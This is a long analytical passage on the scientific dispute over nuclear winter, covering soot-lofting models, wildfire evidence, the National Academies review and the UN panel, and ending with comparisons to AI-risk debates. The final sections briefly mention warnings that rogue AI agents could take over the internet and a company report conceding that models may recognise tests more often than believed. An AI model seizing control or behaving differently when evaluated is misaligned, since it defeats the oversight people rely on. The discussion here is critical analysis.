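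A Canadian climate model that nobody had used to study nuclear war before has since given a similar lifetime. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated the release of 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in the first week of January, at roughly 9 to 14 kilometres. More than two-thirds of it stayed below about 15 kilometres and came down within a year. The soot above that height took about three and a half years to decline to 37 percent of its peak, compared with the 8.7 years Mills and colleagues had calculated.

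The share of soot that climbed grew with the amount released, because more soot caused more heating. The upper layer held at most 2.0 of the 12 Tg in the smallest case and 5.2 of the 24 Tg in the largest. Doubling the soot therefore more than tripled the average cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62°C. In the first summer after the 12 Tg war, the world's surface warmed by about 0.36°C, partly because the heated smoky air sent more infrared radiation to the ground.

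The model probably removes soot too fast. It represents the stratosphere coarsely, and it treats all soot as water-attracting from the start, so rain washes it out easily. Starting the simulation in winter would also have reduced the lofting. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common shortcut of assuming that soot at 9 kilometres is already too high for weather to remove.

### Why a plume needs water

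In 2022 two atmospheric scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated whether the heat of a fire could carry soot to the stratosphere without the heat released by condensing water. Rising dry air expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre. In their example the surrounding air cools with height by only about 6°C per kilometre, so the temperature difference between the plume and its surroundings shrinks by about 4°C per kilometre. To climb from 1 kilometre to the tropical stratosphere at 15 kilometres, the plume would have to start nearly 60°C hotter than the air around it. A real plume also mixes with that colder air, which raises the requirement to about 300°C for a fire with a radius of 1 kilometre.

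When the two scientists simulated intense city fires, the plumes were only about 20 to 30°C warmer than the surrounding air at a height of 1 kilometre. They concluded that a dry plume rises at most halfway to the tropical stratosphere, however large the fire.

Moist air supplies additional heat. As it rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases latent heat, the energy that originally evaporated the water. This lifts ordinary thunderstorms to the edge of the stratosphere, even though they start with far less heat at the ground. The Berkeley scientists simulated a fire like the Los Alamos one in the Los Alamos atmosphere. The soot settled at about 5 kilometres in dry air but rose to 12 kilometres, the bottom of the stratosphere there, at 70 percent humidity. The Livermore team had found a similar effect. When it switched off latent heat, its soot settled at about 8 kilometres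 instead of 15.

Redfern and colleagues, who included Toon, simulated how weather affects weaker fires. They used logging debris as the fuel, at 13 kilograms per square metre, because it was the densest available in their model. None of the fires became a firestorm. The table shows where the smoke from a fire with a 2-kilometre radius was after 90 minutes.

| Wind and humidity | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
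|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s, dry | 0.01% | none |
| 2.5 m/s, dry | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 m/s, 25% humidity | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 m/s, 75% humidity | 31% | 7% |

Slightly moist air was worse at lifting smoke than dry air, because the moisture produced rain that dragged smoky air down without adding much lift. The figures for 9 kilometres matter because sunlight can keep lifting smoke after the fire is out, an effect this model did not include. In climate simulations by Toon and others, smoke that started 3.5 to 7 kilometres below the stratosphere eventually reached it.

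The speed of burning matters as well as the amount of fuel. The Berkeley scientists assumed that most of the 9 kilograms in the Los Alamos fire burned in about an hour, which gives about 40 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Livermore's weakest fire gave off 10 kilowatts, a rate at which 10 kilograms of wood would last about four hours. This difference in speed probably explains why a similar amount of fuel sent soot to the stratosphere in one study and not in the other. In simulations of the Australian fires, presented in 2026, the change was also abrupt, and storm clouds formed only when the fire's heat exceeded 50 kilowatts per square metre.

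The cloud's water has to come mostly from the surrounding air. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) reports that moisture in the fuel does not feed the cloud and weakens the fire, because drying the fuel uses up energy. A fire in a city of dry timber and plastic would therefore be no less able to form such a cloud than a fire in a living forest. The simulations also showed that, in light winds, cold air sinking out of the rain can fan the fire below.

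The Berkeley work seriously weakens the Los Alamos conclusion, because the Los Alamos model left out condensation and so was bound to keep the soot at low altitude. But it does not establish the opposite conclusion, because its soot was a passive marker that rain could not remove, and the cloud that lifts real soot also rains. In Banta's simulations from the 1980s, rain removed less than 5 percent of the soot in most cases. Toon's group assumes 20 percent, and the National Academies still call this removal a major unknown.

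### What forest fires have shown

Large wildfires can create their own thunderstorms, known as pyrocumulonimbus clouds. On 12 August 2017, five of these storms, mostly over British Columbia, put 0.1 to 0.3 Tg of smoke into the lower stratosphere, about as much material as a moderate volcanic eruption. Pengfei Yu, Toon, Robock and others reported in 2019 that sunlight then lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Satellites could detect it for more than eight months.

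The Australian fires of 2019–2020 were larger still, burning 5.8 million hectares. Cheung and colleagues cite an estimate that the fires put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, 2.5 percent of it soot. The plumes rose as high as 16 kilometres, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*. One cloud of smoke then climbed to 35 kilometres, as *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) records, and the haze in the southern stratosphere outside the tropics tripled in thickness.

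Manvendra Dubey, whose team at Los Alamos also studied these fires, told Lab Manager that solar heating had helped the smoke last about 16 months. He said the team's new study "unequivocally validates" the self-lofting that Robert Malone had predicted at the laboratory in the 1980s. The two sides therefore no longer dispute self-lofting.

At 2.5 percent soot, the Australian smoke contained about 22,000 tonnes of it, less than half of the 50,000 tonnes that each of the 100 fires contributes in the 5 Tg case. Kuwait's oil wells had produced about 24,000 tonnes a week in 1991, and almost none of it reached the stratosphere. The Australian smoke had started much higher, above nearly all the rain. Even a small amount of soot can evidently keep rising if a storm first carries it that high.

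The agreement between models and wildfire smoke is less independent than it looks. Yu's group inferred that the 2017 smoke was about 2 percent soot by finding the share that made their model's plume rise as fast as the real one. Grid spacing may also affect the results. In *The Dynamics of Megafire Smoke Plumes in Climate Models*, Guimond, Reisner and Dubey (2023) simulated one wildfire plume at spacings from 2 degrees of latitude down to 7 kilometres to find out how fine the grid must be before the result stops changing.

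Wildfires provide even less evidence about the first few hours of a city fire. Smoke from most wildfires never reaches the stratosphere, and scientists have studied the fires whose smoke did. Wildfires also usually burn along a moving front, not across a whole district at once. City smoke should be blacker, so sunlight would heat it faster. It should also last longer, because ozone slowly destroys the organic matter that makes up most forest smoke. These differences strengthen the case for nuclear winter. But cities also contain concrete, which doesn't burn, and collapsed buildings could bury some of the fuel.

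### How much is there to burn?

Robock's group has spent several years replacing its rough estimate of fuel with an inventory of real buildings. In *COMBUST* (2025), Uhl, Cook and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, mapped the burnable mass of the mainland United States in 250-metre squares, using satellite data, property records and statistics on cars. The average was 20.8 tonnes per person, with a range of 16 to 24, roughly twice the 11 tonnes that Toon assumed in 2007.

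The paper suggests that the difference might arise partly because its inventory includes the contents of buildings, but contents make up only 2.6 tonnes and so can explain little of it. Most of the mass is in the structure of single-family houses, which Americans usually build of wood. The inventory therefore shows that Toon's figure was not too high for the United States, but it provides little evidence about concrete apartment blocks in Karachi or Mumbai.

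The figure for contents is more useful there. Toon's estimate for India of 350 kilograms of fuel per square metre corresponds to about 32,000 residents per square kilometre. If Los Alamos is right about concrete and only the contents of buildings would burn, residents who each owned as much as an American would supply about 84 kilograms per square metre, twice the firestorm threshold. If they owned a third as much, the figure would be 28, and a firestorm would be unlikely. Whether a crowded concrete city could sustain a firestorm therefore depends on how much its residents own.

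### The measurements that would help most

The main designs compare as follows. Fuel is in kilograms per square metre.

| Study | Fuel | Air around the plume | Height of the soot | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues (2007) | 350 in the estimate for India | no plume simulated | assumed, 9–14 km | 1.25°C cooling; soot falls to 37% in 6 years |
| Los Alamos (2018) | about 9 | dry | mostly below 12 km | small, gone within 5 years |
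| Livermore (2020), light fuel | 10 | moist | troposphere | none on global average |
| Livermore (2020), heavy fuel | 160 | moist | stratosphere | 1–1.5°C cooling; about 4 years |
| Berkeley (2022) | about 9, burned in an hour | dry, then moist | 5 km dry, 12 km moist | not simulated |

These studies are all consistent with the claims that 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world noticeably and that slow fires in thinly built suburbs would not put it there. Their results differ for the cases in between, which probably include most real targets.

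The cheapest useful measurement would be a version of the American inventory for cities in India and Pakistan that counts wood, plastic, paper and fuel oil separately. Satellites can already measure the size and height of the buildings. Someone would still have to survey their contents, but that work doesn't require a nuclear laboratory.

Fire tests could then establish how quickly such buildings burn, standing or as rubble, and how much soot they give off. The tests would have to be large, because a small fire gets plenty of air and a mass fire may not. A fire short of oxygen burns more slowly but makes blacker smoke, so the shortage could either weaken or strengthen the effect on the climate.

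How much soot rain removes is harder to measure, but aircraft could measure it during the next large wildfire that burns into a town. Carbon monoxide rises from the fire with the soot, and rain hardly removes it. If the ratio of soot to carbon monoxide is 40 percent lower at the top of the cloud than near the ground, the cloud has removed about 40 percent of the soot. The National Academies have asked for field measurements of emissions from such fires and for plume models that include moisture and the removal of particles.

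The modellers could also learn a good deal without new data. Los Alamos has a detailed model of how fire spreads through buildings, and Livermore has a plume model that includes moisture. If the two laboratories ran both models with the same city and weather, and let the fire burn until the fuel ran out, they could measure how much of their disagreement comes from the choice of Atlanta and how much from the assumption of dry air.

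## The National Academies review and the United Nations panel, 2021–2026

The US Congress asked for an official review of the science partly because studies of soot had contradicted each other. In its defence authorisation act for 2021, it directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, to commission the review from the National Academies. The Academies published it on 25 June 2025, forty years after their last full study of the subject. Six months earlier, the United Nations General Assembly had voted to set up its own scientific panel.

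A 2023 National Academies report on nuclear risk found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war covered mainly immediate effects and military objectives. A Common Dreams article that urged the United States to support the UN study cites the report. In April 2024 the science academies of the G7 countries warned that the worst nuclear wars could cause extinctions "on the scale of a mass extinction".

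### Terms and membership

The NNSA paid for the review, but the committee that wrote it was mixed. Its 15 members came mostly from universities and national laboratories, according to the National Academies. Katherine Lundquist of Livermore had helped write the laboratory's 2020 study, and Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado had published with Toon and Robock on ozone loss. The committee also heard from Robock and Toon and from Jon Reisner, who had led the 2018 Los Alamos study.

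The first of the committee's two phases dealt with the source term, which is the amount, kind and height of smoke that a war would put into the atmosphere. This phase drew on classified information, so only members with security clearances took part. Outsiders cannot fully check the committee's work on the source term, which is the step that scientists dispute most. The second phase was public and followed the whole chain from explosions to economic damage.

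Congress had asked only about effects other than fallout. Scientists have studied radiation for decades, and leaving it out kept the task manageable. But the review cannot give the total harm from a nuclear war or settle a question Weinberger raised in 1985, whether exploding warheads closer to the ground would do more harm through fallout than it would prevent by reducing smoke.

### Four wars and no forecast

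The committee described four nuclear war scenarios for modellers to use. It based the largest on a war between the United States and Russia, the next on one between the United States and China, and the third on one between India and Pakistan. In the fourth, a country explodes a single warhead to show its resolve. Each yield below is the total for the warheads that the National Academies list for that scenario. "City" means a place with more than 100,000 people.

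| War | Warheads | In or next to cities | Total yield | Yield in or next to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000 | 400 | 815 Mt | 88 Mt |
| Moderate | 400 | 180 | 154 Mt | 84 Mt |
| Regional | 150 | 20 | 3 Mt | 0.4 Mt |
| Single warhead | 1 | 0 | 0.02 Mt | 0 |

The "moderate" war uses a fifth as many warheads as the large one but hits cities with almost as much explosive power. It might burn less of the cities, because 150 of the 180 warheads used on them explode at or near the ground.

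The regional war is much milder than the one Toon's group imagined in 2007, because the committee assumed that both sides would mainly attack military targets outside cities rather than the most crowded districts. In the standard 5 Tg case, each 15-kiloton bomb produces about 50,000 tonnes of soot. At that rate, the committee's 20 city bombs of 20 kilotons would produce 1.0 to 1.3 Tg, depending on how much more the larger bombs burned. This would remove about 3 watts of sunlight per square metre, based on the National Academies' estimate of 2.7 watts per teragram. That is somewhat less than Mount Pinatubo removed at its peak, but it would last longer. Fires at the other 130 targets would add to the total. The choice of targets can therefore change the forecast for a small war about as much as the disputed assumptions about fuel.

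The committee did not make this calculation. It ran no models and did not estimate soot, cooling or deaths for any of the four wars. Congress had asked it to review what scientists know and how good their tools are, and it did so. But the 1985 committee, with much poorer tools, had estimated 180 million tonnes of smoke for its main case, within a range of 20 to 650 million. Even a range that wide would have helped officials, who will learn from the 2025 review what is uncertain but not whether a war with 150 warheads would threaten harvests.

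The committee assumed that countries would use about half of their arsenals. It reasoned that some warheads would be in reserve or under maintenance, and that others would fail or be destroyed by enemy attacks and defences. Governments might also escalate in steps and stop before using everything. These are good reasons, but they do not rule out a larger war, and the committee wrote that the true numbers could be more than double its own or less than half. It gave no probability for any of the four wars. It also left out a three-way war between the United States, Russia and China, although China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

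### The least certain steps

The National Academies considered the climate models "relatively robust" and most of the other steps much less so. Among the physical steps, they were least certain about the fires and their emissions. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. Nobody knows how differently rubble burns from standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do after an attack.

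The effects on living things are also uncertain, because most research on climate and ecosystems concerns slow warming. Ecologists cannot simply reverse those results to predict what sudden cooling would do. Forests in cold regions would probably grow less, but plants in some dry regions might grow more, because cooler air draws less water out of the soil. The committee was even less sure how people, markets and governments would respond. It said that, paradoxically, policymakers most need answers about the subjects scientists understand least.

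At the launch, committee members were a little more specific about small wars. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only the larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that the outcome of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances. This gives some support to those who doubt the India–Pakistan forecasts, though it was an expert judgement and not based on a new calculation.

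The committee mainly recommended a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups give their models the same inputs and compare the results to see how much of a disagreement comes from the models themselves. Climate scientists have run more than 30 of these for other questions. The committee wanted one project for each group of steps. Military experts would agree on a range of wars, and fire scientists would use it to estimate the smoke. They would pass a low and a high figure to the climate modellers, who would pass their own low and high figures to specialists in crops and trade. Each group could then study its own step without waiting for the earlier results to become certain.

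This is a sensible way to deal with the soot dispute, because Los Alamos, Livermore and the universities have mostly used different cities, weather and fuel. But the committee called its list of recommendations "daunting" and declined to rank them, so an agency with little money gets no advice on where to start. By August 2026 the main federal agencies were still not funding the subject, according to Robock, Xia and Mian.

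### Do the findings follow the employer?

In an October 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, the historian Andrew Ross argued that the National Academies committee had described the disagreement among scientists without explaining it. He wrote that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally find that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at the NNSA's laboratories find that it probably would not. He attributed the difference to the laboratories' interests, since they design the weapons that a first strike requires and self-deterrence would make those weapons harder to justify.

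Ross also criticised the laboratories, writing that their scientists do not collaborate with university researchers, who have to learn about the laboratories' studies from conferences and publications. He quoted Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who told the committee in September 2023 that scientists needed to be "very even handed" because the subject had implications for national security. Dubey also suggested that other countries were less guided by science than the United States. Ross replied that being impartial does not mean preferring moderate estimates to severe ones.

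That reply is correct, but the pattern Ross describes is weaker than he suggests. Livermore's studies of 1983 and 2020 both found that nuclear war could cool the climate. Los Alamos modellers described self-lofting in 1986, and Dubey's team later confirmed it in wildfire smoke. Ross cites only one climate study from the laboratories, the 2018 Los Alamos study, which fits his argument best. Several prominent doubters also worked at universities, including George Rathjens and Kerry Emanuel at MIT. Ross's pattern fits senior figures such as Edward Teller better than it fits the people who ran the models.

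Differences in method explain much of the recent disagreement without appeal to motives. Los Alamos left out the heat from condensing water, and most of the university studies assumed that the smoke would start high in the atmosphere.

Ross also goes too far when he infers from Dubey's remarks that laboratory scientists seem to want a first-strike posture. Dubey had said national security was not his field. Neither he nor the laboratories seem to have answered Ross in print.

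University scientists could face the same kind of charge, since several of them campaign for disarmament and rely on private foundations. Ross mentions a new coalition that recruits in university physics departments and wants eventual nuclear disarmament, but he does not ask whether such commitments might affect research. He accepts that neither side was politically neutral in the 1980s and that criticism of the university scientists is not always suspect.

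His argument is more convincing about which questions institutions choose to study. The Pentagon, for example, long neglected to study fire. An employer can influence that choice even if all its scientists are honest.

### The United Nations panel

The UN had last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study. UNA-UK, a British group that campaigns in support of the UN, reports that 144 countries voted for it, including eight members of NATO. Britain, France and Russia voted against, and the United States abstained. China was the only nuclear-armed country in favour, which Ross used as evidence against Dubey's remark about other countries.

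The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* takes these governments' opposition as proof that they know how destructive their weapons are and want to hide it from the public. That is a guess about their motives, and they could hardly hide results that universities publish openly. They may have opposed the study because they expected it to help campaigns against nuclear weapons.

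The panel's task is broader than that of the National Academies. The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists the panel's subjects as climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, over periods from days to decades. The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in July 2025 from government nominees and people who had answered a public call. They serve as individuals and must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

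UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war* lists people from both sides of the division that Ross described. The panel includes Dubey and Georgiy Stenchikov, Aleksandrov's former co-author. Zhao Wuwen comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Other members include physicians, radiation specialists, an expert on poultry nutrition, a veterinarian and Peter Klimek, who directs an Austrian institute that studies supply chains. At least two members belong to scientific groups that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

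The panel's seven official research areas do not include fire science or military planning. This is a serious gap, because the National Academies had just identified fires and the way a war is fought as two of the least certain steps. The panel can consult outsiders, and Dubey has studied wildfire smoke, but the panel seems better equipped to assess radiation, health and food than to estimate how much soot a war would produce.

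Its leaders will also have to show that they have not decided the answer in advance. The chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, and one of her deputies is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki as a child and spent his career treating other survivors. At the first meeting, in September 2025, Tomonaga told reporters that the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Few people have a better claim to speak about nuclear weapons, but no study has shown that nuclear war would cause human extinction, and even Turco did not believe that nuclear winter could cause it alone. If the panel's report supports a weaker conclusion, critics will quote Tomonaga's remark against it.

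On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners at UN headquarters in New York. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), participants asked the panel to draw on economics, epidemiology and international security, and to hear from communities affected by nuclear weapons. They also discussed how the panel's findings, still a year away, could support disarmament talks.

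### From smoke to supply chains

Two publications from the autumn of 2026 show how far the subject has spread beyond atmospheric science. In October the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* by Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York. Ritchie draws on research into civilisational collapse and into how failures spread from one system to another. Food, energy, trade and finance now depend closely on each other, and companies have built them for efficiency, with little spare capacity. Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear war could therefore make food prices soar and water and power systems fail far from the explosions.

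In November Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, followed with a collection of papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). It grew out of a workshop in Stockholm that June, where natural scientists met political scientists, lawyers, campaigners and officials, with special attention to the Nordic countries. A main conclusion in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) was that any use of nuclear weapons would be a "global systems crisis", not a local military event.

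This approach makes the case for worldwide harm less dependent on soot. A war that destroyed major ports or set off a financial panic could cause hunger in distant countries even if rain washed out all the smoke. Someone who accepts the Los Alamos results would still have to answer that argument. But the argument relies on forecasts of how people and markets would behave, which the National Academies rank among the least certain. Modellers can test self-lofting against the smoke from a large wildfire, but for a breakdown of world trade after a nuclear attack they have only loose comparisons, such as the shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic.

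## What the case says about outside disciplines and AI risk

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also moved from imagining a single sudden disaster to imagining failures that spread. In "Today's AI Threat", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 2024, the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI with nuclear winter. The previous May, hundreds of leading figures in AI had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack objected to treating AI like a missile attack, with sudden and extreme effects. They traced that picture to the early Cold War, before scientists understood the slower effects of nuclear war. They found it more useful to treat AI like nuclear winter, as a disturbance to global systems with uncertain effects that build on one another.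 They gave disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media as examples that had already begun. They also warned that all-or-nothing thinking had helped to make the arms race dangerous.

The comparison draws attention to a wider range of harms, but nuclear winter is an awkward example to use against all-or-nothing thinking. Sagan based his policy on a threshold and spoke of extinction, and other scientists took several years to shift the debate to failed harvests. A nuclear winter also begins with a decision to fire, whereas false news can spread without anyone deciding to harm the world.

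Seth Baum and three co-authors considered more precedents in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2022), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Their nuclear example was the race to build the first atomic bombs, but their conclusions fit nuclear winter well. They found that people may not act on a risk even when it is extremely severe. Incentives and outlook influence how people see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and attempts to reduce it often depend on the support of those who stand to lose from them. Attempts to reduce the risk of nuclear winter got little such support, and the Pentagon decided against even counting fire damage in its war plans.

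Drawing on earlier work on global dangers, Beard and Bronson (2023) advise today's researchers to repeat their key messages, model extreme scenarios, manage the pace of research and publish their findings. The history of nuclear winter supports publication more clearly than repetition, because Sagan's most repeated messages included a threshold for nuclear winter that other researchers soon dropped.

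*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists reasons for caution: AI is software, it is advancing at unprecedented speed, and private companies lead it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. The review adds that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. These authors mostly argue from broad similarities, so closer parallels between the nuclear winter and AI risk disputes are inferences from what happened in each.

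### Who frames the risk and who objects

Computer scientists and philosophers did most of the early work on whether AI could threaten human survival. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces how that work became a field of research. Scholars from other disciplines soon questioned how the field defined its subject. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, who included economists and political theorists, argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social, and tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science*, that technologists alone should not decide which risks count. The following year Shazeda Ahmed and others studied AI safety as a community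 with its own forums, funders and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They described its close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good.

By 2026, some of the most alarming forecasts were coming from the companies that build AI, as Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Bryant also describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that swarms of rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the internet in as little as six months. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), who collected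 similar fears in Silicon Valley, quotes Elon Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots murder everyone in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*.

In 1983, outsiders raised the alarm about nuclear winter, and the institutions in charge of nuclear weapons mostly played it down. The positions are nearly reversed with AI, where people inside the leading companies raise the alarm and many of their critics argue that they have misdescribed the danger.

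Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people expect AI to transform society and whether they take seriously the things that could slow its effects, such as laws, habits and organisations. Many AI executives expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors say that some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology. At the other extreme are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit them. The three authors expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that people and institutions set. They want a range of defences against its risks and call resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected.

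Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are computer scientists, so the dispute is not simply between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders also disagree with each other. Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) mapped pathways from AI to human extinction. In the same month, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) by Mueller, another security scholar, placed such forecasts in a long line of mistaken ones. A person's discipline predicts their view of AI about as poorly as a scientist's employer predicted their view of nuclear winter.

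### Bringing a method from another field

The TTAPS group could influence specialists who disliked its politics because it had a method that other scientists could use and correct. If AI is similar, outsiders will persuade specialists mainly with results that others can reproduce.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text and match photographs of faces. She calls it a marketing term from the start, because the scientists who coined it in the 1950s needed a label that would appeal to a funder. Her point is a useful check on forecasts, since skill at chess is poor evidence about an agent that writes and runs its own code, but the danger from such an agent does not depend on what people call it.

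Kapoor and his co-authors come closer to a method. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), since both changed society greatly without behaving like a separate species. In newer work, Kapoor's group looks for the particular step that holds a change back. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask which parts of testing could safely go faster.

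Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself, but most of the evidence comes from tasks where success is easy to check. Kapoor's group has also tested AI agents on open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. That result applies only to the models tested and could be out of date within months, so the group plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer ones. Like the TTAPS calculation, these tests give other people something definite to check, and the results could prove the researchers wrong.

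Outsiders also need to get the details right. *EA on nuclear war and expertise*, by a naval history blogger who works for a large defence contractor, warns effective altruists that getting the basics of defence wrong can ruin their credibility with specialists. The TTAPS group took this risk when it modelled a 100 Mt attack without giving a detailed military reason for it.

AI researchers who forecast catastrophe face the same difficulty that the TTAPS group had with military targets and the contents of cities. They specialize in how models work, but many of the disasters they describe would depend on epidemics, power grids, markets or governments, which are outside their expertise.

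### Chains of estimates

Nuclear winter has one main mechanism, and scientists can state their disagreement in teragrams of soot. AI risk has no comparable unit, because the harms range from fake videos to extinction and have different causes. The general warning about AI is therefore harder to refute, since researchers could rule out one of Klare's pathways and the others would remain. The forecast of a long nuclear winter would fail if soot could not reach the stratosphere.

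Without a common measure, people compare probabilities reached in very different ways. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, by a contractor for an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. The author concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should support work on AI instead. Hubinger's ten-year estimate for AI is more than a billion times the ten-year nuclear risk implied by that figure.

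The nuclear figure is far too precise to support such a comparison. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation overlooks something important, and the true yearly risk in that case is one in a million, that possibility alone adds one in a billion to the yearly risk, about 170 times the calculated figure. Hubinger's estimate, by contrast, is an expert's judgement with no agreed calculation behind it, so nobody can find the faulty step and correct it, as other scientists did for TTAPS. The author may still be right about where the money should go, since nobody has shown how nuclear war would kill the last people in places like Tasmania.

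Companies also use chains of reasoning, but to argue that the danger is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, how the company trained its current models, and its assessment of them. For each kind, Anthropic says only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

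Four moderate reassurances add up to a strong one only if they are largely independent. If four checks each miss a hidden fault one time in four and fail independently, all four will miss it only once in 256 times. If one blind spot causes all the failures, all four will miss it one time in four, which is no better than a single check. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be a blind spot of this kind. The early nuclear winter calculations had a similar problem because they used the same figures for smoke.

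### The worst case and the likely one

AI researchers who warn of extinction mostly argue that it is possible and that nobody should accept the risk, while sceptics ask how likely it is. Martin found a similar division in the dispute over nuclear winter. Mueller supports the sceptics with past predictions of catastrophe that did not come true. After the First World War, a British prime minister and others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

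These examples count heavily against people who said that disaster was certain, but much less against someone who gives it a 10 percent chance, because that person expects no disaster nine times out of ten. If experts issued ten independent warnings, each correctly giving a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 35 percent chance that none of the disasters happened. Mueller's list can make people suspicious of confident predictions, but it cannot show that 10 percent is too high.

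People who warn about AI risk cannot earn much trust from a forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction, because almost any outcome short of extinction is consistent with it. They could earn more with forecasts that events might soon contradict. Amodei's warning about rogue agents gives six months only as the earliest a takeover could happen, so six months without one would not refute it. Sagan's forecast for Kuwait was wrong and damaged his credibility, but it was more useful in this respect because everyone could see within a year that the monsoon had not failed.

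### Warnings from people who profit

Critics of the TTAPS group suspected that its members wanted disarmament and had found a calculation that supported it. Hubinger and Amodei work for a company that sells the technology they warn about, so their interest is different. A warning that could hurt the speaker's business is usually more believable than one that helps it. But calling a product powerful enough to end civilisation may also impress customers and investors, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals more than a rich company.

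One way to judge Anthropic's sincerity is to look at what it gives up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange about this between Amodei and the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed nine actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei answered that several of these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the industry. He defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. He then listed sacrifices the company had made, including support for a California safety law, strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to a powerful model. He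 wrote that his strategy is to set an example for the whole industry, and that this works far better from a leading position.

Both lists are relevant, since Amodei's shows that the company has paid for safety and Calvin's shows that it is still speeding up the technology it calls dangerous. The company's strategy explains how both can be true. It is also convenient for the company, because it makes staying ahead of competitors a duty. As with the TTAPS group, none of this can establish whether the forecast is correct.

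Sagan took his warning to a mass audience within weeks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety has the opposite fault, because its technical community warned of the danger before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. A coalition would help but might not be enough, since Sagan's huge audience did not change the war plans.

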